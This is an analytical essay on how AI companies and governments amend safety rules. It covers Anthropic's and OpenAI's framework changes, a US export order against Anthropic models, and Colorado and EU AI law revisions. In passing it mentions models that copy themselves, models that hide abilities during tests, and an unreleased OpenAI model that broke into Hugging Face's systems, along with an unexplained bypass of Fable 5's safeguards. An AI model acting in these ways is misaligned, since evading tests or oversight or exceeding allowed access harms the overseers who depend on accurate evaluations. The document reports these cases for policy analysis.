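A rule that is too loose can lead to deaths, and one that is too strict can drive away people who have nobody else to talk to. The first danger is much better documented, with named victims, court cases, OpenAI's estimate of how many users are at risk, and tests covering thousands of conversations. The evidence for the second consists of small surveys, interviews and theory. People who close the app and tell nobody leave little trace, as do patients who never hear of a drug that came too late for them.

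But better documentation doesn't show how many deaths a looser rule would cause. Someone who died after talking to a chatbot might have died anyway, and court files are unlikely to include people a chatbot helped through a bad night.

Whether a referral does more good than harm depends on four numbers: how many people it leads to call a crisis line, how often calling prevents serious harm, how many people it leads to stop seeking help, and how often stopping leads to serious harm. None of the studies described here measured any of them. Suppose a referral shown to 1,000 people in distress leads 20 to call who otherwise wouldn't have, and 30 others to stop seeking help. If calling prevents serious harm for one caller in ten, the referral prevents two cases. If stopping leads to serious harm for one person in 50, the referral causes 0.6 cases and is worth having. If stopping leads to serious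 harm for one person in ten, the referral causes three cases and does more harm than good.

The existing evidence favours keeping the first referral to a crisis line, because these lines help people who call and most of the professionals interviewed wanted chatbots to mention them. Ending the conversation afterwards has much less support, and the state laws don't require it. OpenAI's safe completions show that a company can train a model to withhold dangerous details without refusing to talk. The main argument against continuing is that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so a chatbot that continues also has to keep checking whether the user is safe.

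Companies could learn more by randomly varying the wording that follows a referral and counting how many people contact a crisis line or a friend, with clinicians overseeing the trial. From July 2027, California will require companies to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, but not how many people followed them.

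## How AI companies amend their own safety frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause work on more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It didn't need a regulator's approval to make that promise, or to replace it in February 2026 with plans, public reports and commitments that depend on what its rivals do.

### How a framework works and who can change it

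A frontier safety framework describes dangerous things a model could do, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards the company must have when a model reaches each one. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then secure the model more tightly and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. The next threshold, "Critical", covers models that could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. These models require safeguards even during development.

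Companies also need a schedule for checking whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests before releasing any model that could plausibly reach a new threshold, and can order slower studies by experts. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

Managers have a lot of influence over both the rules and their application. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the board and decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for the company to go ahead. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and can recommend changes to the framework. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the group's advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

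Anthropic has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may not hear of an amendment until it applies.

### Anthropic's changes since 2023

Anthropic publishes a log of its amendments, usually with reasons. The table shows six of the main amendments up to version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current in early December 2026.

| Date | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason | Kind of reason |
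|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every three months | Every six months, or after a fourfold rise in effective compute | Teams tested often instead of thoroughly | Observed effect |
| October 2024 | A model that can survive and copy itself needs stricter safeguards | Such a model needs more tests | Early forms of this ability don't call for those safeguards | New view of the risk |
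| March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level by the time models reach this one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Capabilities don't come in neat levels | Practical difficulty |
| May 2025 | Security must withstand most insiders | Sophisticated insiders don't count | Few employees could steal a model | New view of the risk |
| February 2026 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Publish plans and risk reports, and delay in some situations | A lone pause could help less careful rivals | Competition |
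| July 2026 | Unclear whether AI that only offsets a slowdown in progress meets the research threshold | It doesn't | The threshold was hard to define | Practical difficulty |

Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods.

Only the first change came from observing how the old rule worked in practice. Anthropic had reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted four lapses. It finished one round of tests three days late, and it replaced some test tasks although the policy arguably required an amendment first. Some tests lacked standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one field, the tests weren't designed to leave the required buffer, a sixfold gap in effective compute between the models tested and dangerous ones.

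Anthropic responded by loosening two of the four rules it had broken. It lengthened the interval and dropped the fixed buffer. It also clarified the rule on tasks and tracked the missing techniques. It said that all four lapses posed minimal risk and that nobody could yet predict the buffer with confidence. If the second claim is right, the old buffer rule required more precision than anyone could achieve. But outsiders had only Anthropic's word that the rule was impossible to follow, rather than just difficult.

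The timing of the next two loosenings looks worse. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to get its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Fifty-two days before the release, it had dropped its commitment to have tests for the next level ready by then. Eight days before the release, it had removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was a likelier cause than theft by an employee. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic could have made it in October 2024, when it last revised that security standard.

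The February 2026 rewrite went much further, changing Anthropic's most important rule because of a forecast about competitors, before anything had gone wrong with the rule. According to the research group GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original pledge covered both development and deployment, and the structure around it lasted through version 2.2. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that the new version reinforced what had worked and improved the rest. The policy itself gives a more specific reason: if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

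The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic sets itself safety goals and grades its progress in public, but doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments. In its risk reports, it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar dangers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This is stricter than the procedure for amending the policy, where the board only has to consult the Trust.

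### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic has revised one threshold twice since that rewrite. A company reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research.

Doubling here means making two normal years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that doubling researchers' productivity wasn't enough, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

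In July, Anthropic decided a harder case, ruling that AI tools wouldn't meet the threshold if they only restored progress to its earlier pace. Suppose progress would have slowed from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3 without the tools, and the tools bring it back to 9. They have doubled the speed, since two years of progress at a factor of 3 (3 × 3 = 9) now take one year, but progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic intends the threshold as a sign of runaway acceleration.

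The July revision made the threshold harder to reach as Anthropic was getting close to it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the models Anthropic had a week later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. If the revision delayed the announcement, it did so by four months at most.

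It is less clear what the announcement requires. Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one it concludes has crossed the threshold. But according to Zinner, Anthropic said the day before the filing that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it, though the company was uncertain. Taken literally, these statements mean that the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, so the review may not be compulsory yet. Anthropic had given METR a private version of its August report without waiting for the rule to apply.

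### OpenAI's 2025 rewrite

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing a "high risk" one with appropriate safeguards. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. OpenAI said it had dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its work.

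However, the new version leaves more to judgement. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework gives no figure for how much is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

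OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework's risks and left it to other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. It now limits the framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and said persuasion didn't fit its criteria. That reason concerns the framework's scope, not how the old rule had worked.

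According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion. Under the old limit, reaching the next level could have blocked a release. OpenAI may be right that election manipulation needs different rules from bioweapons, but not every company agrees. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024.

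The same rewrite made OpenAI's rules stricter in other places. It made AI self-improvement a separate tracked risk and required safeguards against misaligned models before OpenAI could use a model rated High for cybersecurity internally at large scale. It also set up research on models that hide their abilities during tests.

### Clauses about rivals

In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that applies if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own safeguards if it rigorously confirms that this has happened, judges that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the other developer.

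Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attackers and those on a rival's equally capable model stop 40%. An attacker with access to both will use the rival's, so OpenAI's extra protection achieves little. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60% and block many fewer harmless users. The argument fails if OpenAI's model is more capable, or if some attackers can't get the rival's. It also lets the least careful developer set the standard. If several companies had a clause allowing this, each could lower its safeguards to just above the worst developer's and still keep its promise to be better.

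OpenAI has to announce any such adjustment, so outsiders should be able to tell when it uses the clause. The company didn't cite a rival in either of its August 2026 statements on Astra, its most dangerous model so far.

Google DeepMind had taken a similar position two months before OpenAI. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same.

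Anthropic's clauses on rivals mostly commit it to more caution, not less. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it promises to match or exceed their safety. But neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. In that case, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

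### Safeguards adopted because danger could not be ruled out

Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so any serious doubt favoured the stricter safeguards.

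OpenAI did much the same in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It announced in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it would treat the model as High for cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it was. OpenAI had three tests: professional hacking puzzles, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass all three. On the web applications it scored 90%, only three points above its predecessor, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent to count as High.

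OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary for a High rating but not sufficient because, for example, the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an attack. Such tests can rule out a High rating for a model that fails them, but they can't show whether a model that passes is dangerous. To reverse the rating, OpenAI would need a harder test that a dangerous model would pass and GPT-5.3-Codex would fail. It has little reason to build one for an old model when newer, more capable ones need testing.

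The definitions make reversal even harder. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures help with new weapons against a world where the best models are those from 2023. A model therefore keeps its rating even if everyone can later get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's old policy required a second assessment of a model while the company was upgrading it to ASL-3 safeguards, but this was to confirm that the model didn't need even stricter ones.

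Neither company appears to have reversed its decision. Anthropic now promises to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as robust as they are now, but it can still retune individual filters, as it did for biology in August. OpenAI also gave a High rating to its later model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by 1 September, after further testing, the company had concluded that Astra had reached that level.

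That doesn't show the GPT-5.3-Codex rating was correct. But as long as models keep improving, a precaution that comes too early for one model will probably suit a later one. A mistaken rating then mostly harms people who use the earlier model in the meantime. The harm lasts longer if the threshold itself is in the wrong place, because every later model will cross it too.

### Whether a promise that can be rewritten is a promise

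In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed ways in which he thought Anthropic had fallen short of its stated values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports the exchange that followed. One of Calvin's charges was that the third version of the scaling policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Another concerned a separate document that Anthropic wrote to comply with new laws, which he said had no binding rules on using models inside the company. (OpenAI has a compliance document too, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.)

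Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. He pointed to choices that had cost the company money, such as the decision to use strong biology filters, and argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier.

Critics argue that a promise matters only when keeping it goes against the company's interests. If the company can rewrite the promise at that point, outsiders learn only what the company currently wants to do. The companies reply that the people who wrote the first frameworks were guessing about models that didn't exist yet. Sticking to a wrong guess can make safety worse, as Anthropic's rushed three-monthly tests may have done.

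If the critics are right, companies would be expected to loosen rules mainly when the rules are about to apply. The change logs contain several examples, including the two amendments shortly before Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's decision on persuasion. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite may be another. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later. But it had already published the main document that crossing the threshold would have required, an analysis of the risk that its model might sabotage its work.

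If the companies are right, amendments should also make rules stricter when there is reason to, and some did. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and one for help to state weapons programmes in 2025. In 2026 it gave the Trust power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and required itself to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports. These additions mostly concern procedure or abilities its models didn't yet have, so they were less of a burden at the time than a pause would have been.

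Timing alone can't settle the argument, because people examine a rule most closely, and find its real faults, just before it applies. The stated reasons are more informative. Anthropic could cite a year of experience for changing its testing schedule, but only a prediction for giving up the pause. Waiting for the prediction to come true would have made the company look even less trustworthy, because it would have been dropping a promise in the middle of a race.

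Astra was a harder test because OpenAI's rule was still in force when it began to cause problems. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it hadn't finished the update by August.

On 7 August OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, while some other work on it continued under the new controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. That day OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety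 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections against cyberattacks, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The company doesn't appear to have published the new framework before the release.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on whether the requirements it wrote in August count as a Critical standard. OpenAI can argue that it specified the requirements and stopped the work that fell short of them. A critic can answer that a company shouldn't write the standard for a model it is about to sell. Either way, OpenAI accepted research delays, as well as monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. The framework may not be the only reason it did so, since another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

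A company could make its promises more credible and keep most of its flexibility by letting stricter rules take effect at once and looser ones only after, say, six months. Under this rule, Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders would have started in November 2025, and the company would have had to meet the old security standard for Claude Opus 4 or hold the model back. The delay would also have prolonged some bad rules, such as the requirement to test every three months, and Anthropic's teams would have had to rush through about two more rounds of tests.

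## How governments withdraw or rewrite AI rules

In 2026, the US government lifted an order against two AI models after 18 days, Colorado replaced its main AI law before anyone had to comply with it, and the EU postponed the central duties of its AI Act six days before the first were due to start. Only the federal order had taken effect, so people could examine the results of that one alone.

### The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

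The Commerce Department's order was meant to keep hostile governments and hackers from using Anthropic's most capable models for cyberattacks. On the evening of 11 June, two days after the launch, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). By Friday evening, the department had told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone.

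The two sides describe that Friday differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order when he refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) quotes a senior official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. Another person close to the company said it had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection.

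Shutting out Americans may have been deliberate. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports a US official's account of a phone call that night between Amodei and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Amodei had read the letter and realised that Anthropic would have to take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the government wanted the shutdown and used the rule about foreign nationals as a legal way to get it.

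Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the US Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter required no vote or public consultation. In it, the department treated a model itself as controlled technology, where earlier rules had covered only weights or source code, and treated use over the internet as an export. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it didn't already have that power.

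Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. The suit ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

### The evidence for and against the order

Anthropic's main argument was the comparison described earlier, in which weaker models found the same software flaws. People outside the company reached a similar conclusion, which matters because Anthropic had a product to get back on the market.

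Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has advised on an international agreement on export controls, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government had reacted far more severely than the report justified. In her view, the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were "quite good" at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", since the signatories used several other models for the same work every day. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they also named models that could reproduce the reported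 results, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7.

These experts weren't entirely disinterested. Anthropic gave Moussouris the report, and people who defend computer systems for a living want the best tools back. But anyone with access to the other models can test their abilities. The letter is good evidence that the behaviour in Amazon's report wasn't unique to Fable 5, but weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker could have got the model to do.

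An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. By this reasoning, a bypass that reaches only routine work still matters in a very capable model, because the next bypass may reach something worse. Anthropic could reply that it had set a wide safety margin so that small bypasses would reach only low-risk material.

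An outsider can't choose between these arguments without knowing whether anyone could have extended Amazon's technique. The US official said the government had run its own tests, but the public accounts don't include the results. Nolan also relayed a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique. If true, that would be a strong reason for the order, but Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company.

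Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked for the missing evidence in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that export restrictions on AI models might sometimes be justified, but only under clear and consistent rules. He also suspected that the administration's hostility towards Anthropic had played a part in the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the department could end such speculation by explaining the threat and the steps needed to remove it.

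### What it took to lift the order

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where, according to the US official, they tried to show that the company had already solved the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency found the first changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more. Anthropic, however, says that CAISI's researchers examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards can still have one gap that worries an intelligence agency.

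The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 approved US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place for them, but he kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5, the version for the general public, stayed offline until the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

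In return, users got the stricter filter described earlier, which blocks harmless coding and debugging more often, though Anthropic hasn't published how much more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable 5 was aligned with US interests. He didn't say that the original order had been too broad. By the government's account, the order worked because it forced a company that had dismissed a warning to repair its product. If the security experts are right, the order harmed legitimate users. They lost the model for more than two weeks and then got it back with a filter that interrupted more of their work, while an attacker could have had the same help from Kimi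 all along.

Anthropic's next step fits the experts' view somewhat better. In September it allowed Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, close to the behaviour that alarmed officials in June. Anthropic had improved its classifiers by then, so the change doesn't prove that the June filter was unnecessary. The company also had commercial reasons for the change. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because its safeguards kept interrupting them, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

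Withdrawing the order didn't restore the earlier situation. While the order was in force, OpenAI held back its new model, GPT-5.6, and put it through government reviews that the company called unsustainable. An official said that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration first. One person familiar with the events described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Companies may keep acting as though a rule exists after the government has withdrawn it, and an unwritten practice is hard to challenge in court or repeal.

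The order may also make the next flaw harder to find. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its report led to Anthropic's best product being taken off the market within a day. The next company to find such a flaw may prefer to tell the developer privately. That could be an improvement if the developer fixes the flaw promptly, but officials believed Anthropic hadn't taken this one seriously.

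### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 act was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating when they help decide who gets a job, a loan, insurance or medical care. It required developers, who make the systems, and deployers, such as the employers and banks that use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's likely effects.

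Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act while complaining of a "complex compliance regime", and soon set up a working group to revise it. He also objected that companies could be held responsible for a system's discriminatory results regardless of intent. Technology companies and other businesses lobbied hard against the act, while consumer groups complained that its exemptions gave companies too many ways to avoid its requirements.

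In August 2025 Robert Rodriguez, the act's lead sponsor in the state senate, proposed replacing it with a simpler law that would have made developers share liability when their systems discriminated. Consumer advocates and unions supported the proposal, and large technology companies opposed it. The negotiations collapsed, and Rodriguez settled for postponing the act from February to June 2026.

Pressure then came from outside the state legislature. In December 2025, President Trump criticised Colorado's act by name in an executive order against state AI laws. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, the state's attorney general joined xAI in asking the court to pause enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The court agreed and extended the pause to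 any law that replaced the act in that session. Companies would therefore have faced little risk of enforcement in June even if the legislature had done nothing.

On 14 May 2026 Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which had passed both houses by overwhelming majorities.

| Duty | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by the system | Yes | Dropped |
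| Run a risk-management programme and assess the system's effects | Yes | Dropped |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Dropped |
| Give deployers technical documentation | Yes | Kept, in a lighter form |
| Tell people that a system will help decide | Yes | Kept |
| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Yes | Kept, with a 30-day deadline |
| Let people correct wrong data and ask for human review | Yes | Kept, with review only where "commercially reasonable" |

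Discrimination remains illegal under other state laws. In lawsuits under those laws, courts will divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and a developer generally won't be liable if the deployer used its system in a way the developer never intended. That gives developers much of the protection they had wanted in 2025. As before, only the attorney general can enforce the AI law. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action.

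Colorado's new law is in one respect harder to avoid than New York City's law on hiring software. An employer in New York can avoid the audit by giving other factors at least as much weight as the software's output. Colorado's duties apply if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the decision, even when a manager makes the final choice. Ranking applicants is one way the output can affect the decision.

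The larger change is who has to look for discrimination. Suppose a tool advances 50% of male applicants and 40% of female ones. A woman it rejects will get an explanation of her own result, and may find that the tool used the wrong employment dates. She won't learn about the gap between men and women, which only appears when someone compares many applicants. The company would have had to look for that gap under the 2024 act, but under the new one this is probably left to a researcher, a lawyer or the attorney general.

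It is hard to say how much protection Colorado gave up, because nobody had to do an assessment there and so there are no results to compare. New York's experience shows that companies can turn a duty to check for bias into a formality, or decide that it doesn't apply to them. Companies might have treated Colorado's assessments the same way, but the assessments might also have been much better, since the attorney general could have demanded to see them.

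### The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest ordinary duties for what it calls high-risk systems. Some stand alone, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or helps the police. Others are parts of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Makers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, and design the systems so that a person can supervise them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for those in products.

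The Act states its duties in general terms. A system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for instance, and the Act leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish these standards in 2025 but didn't. Some national governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. Without standards, a small company would have had to work out for itself what the law required and hope that a regulator later agreed.

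In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies called for a two-year pause in the rules, which the Commission publicly ruled out. In November it proposed a similar delay, giving the missing standards as its main reason. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider package of changes to EU digital law that the Commission estimated would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

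The Commission first wanted to tie the new dates to the standards. The duties would start some months after it confirmed that companies had the support they needed, with a final deadline in case that never happened. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, moves the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products. Companies gained certainty, but the duties will start even if the standards are late again, unless the EU postpones them a second time.

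In November 2025, before the Commission published its plan, 127 civil-society organisations, including trade unions and digital-rights groups, responded to leaked drafts. They warned that the whole package would be the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Much of their criticism concerned privacy law. On the AI Act, campaigners argued that people would go without protection for longer, and that companies that had prepared on time would be worse off than those that had waited and lobbied.

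The effects of a delay can also outlast it. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply eventually. A hiring tool that a company starts selling in 2027 may therefore stay outside the rules for years, although under the old timetable it would have had to comply from its first day on the market. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then change as little as possible.

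The objectors did win on registration. The Commission had proposed that companies should no longer have to register a system in the EU's public database if it falls in a listed high-risk area but they decide it isn't high-risk. The EU's data protection authorities also opposed this, and legislators kept the requirement. The database should let outsiders see who has claimed an exemption, which the researchers in New York couldn't find out about the hundreds of employers they searched.

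Legislators also added the two bans mentioned earlier, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, followed a scandal around the turn of the year, when users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Unlike the postponement of some duties, which the EU made because of problems it expected, the bans responded to harm that people had already suffered.

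### Whether changing an unused rule corrects an error

The duties that Colorado dropped and the EU postponed had never applied, so they had hardly any effects to compare with their purpose. Some companies had spent money preparing, but nobody had counted how many unfair decisions the duties prevented or how much a typical company paid per system once it complied. Legislators relied on forecasts and cost estimates, and they acted under pressure from companies, from competition with other economies and, in Colorado's case, from the US president.

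Whether a rule is worth keeping depends on the harm it prevents as well as its cost, so even a good cost estimate isn't enough to justify repeal. Suppose a set of duties would cost companies €100 million a year and prevent 5,000 people from wrongly losing a job or a loan. The duties are worth having if the average wrongful decision does more than €20,000 of harm. If they would protect only 500 people, the harm would have to exceed €200,000. The companies that would bear the cost can usually estimate it well, though they have a reason to estimate high, while most people who would benefit don't know that they would.

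Legislators can sometimes find a mistake before a rule takes effect, such as a duty that contradicts another law or depends on something that doesn't exist. The EU AI Act's timetable was a mistake of this kind, because it depended on companies having standards to work from by August 2026, and it was clear beforehand that they wouldn't. Moving the date corrects that error, but the missing standards don't explain why 16 months was the right delay or why tools launched in the meantime should escape the duties afterwards.

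Colorado's case is harder to describe as a correction, because the change doesn't show that the original duties would have failed. The legislature may have been right that risk programmes and assessments would have cost more than they achieved, and Polis had said as much from the day he signed the act. But he had no more evidence about their effects in 2026 than in 2024. Lawmakers changed their minds about how much protection to ask companies to pay for. Elected politicians are entitled to make that choice, and a working group and two large majorities are a respectable way to make it.

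A reasonable argument against waiting for better evidence is that it would be expensive to make thousands of companies build compliance programmes just to learn whether the programmes work. Waiting could also make a bad rule permanent, because companies that had paid to comply would, like Tullock's taxi drivers, have less reason to want repeal. A law is easiest to change before it applies, which is also when people know least about it. The British scholar David Collingridge described the same dilemma for new technologies in 1980. Society can change them easily early on but can't yet foresee their effects, and by the time the effects are clear, the technologies are hard to change.

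Governments could reduce the problem by starting a new duty on a small scale. The EU could have applied the high-risk duties in 2026 only to hiring software, or only to systems that public bodies buy, and postponed the rest. Colorado could have kept impact assessments for its largest employers. Within a year, regulators would have known what an assessment costs and how often it reveals unnoticed discrimination. A small start would have been unfair to the companies that had to go first, and they would certainly have objected. Because standards were missing, the EU would also have had to give those companies temporary guidance.

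The American order shows that evidence alone isn't enough to change a rule either. Within days, outsiders named other models that could do what had alarmed the government, and users in several countries could describe what they had lost. One MP said British hospitals had been testing the model. But the department didn't have to respond to any of this publicly, and the order ended when officials were satisfied with a new filter.

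Colorado will have its first chance to collect real figures in 2027, when companies will have to offer people a human review of many decisions that go against them. If few people ask for a review, the notices may be too hard to find or understand. Frequent requests that often lead reviewers to overturn the decision would show that the systems are making mistakes the company didn't catch beforehand, giving the state some evidence for bringing back the duty to look for such mistakes.

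## Expiry dates and mandatory reviews

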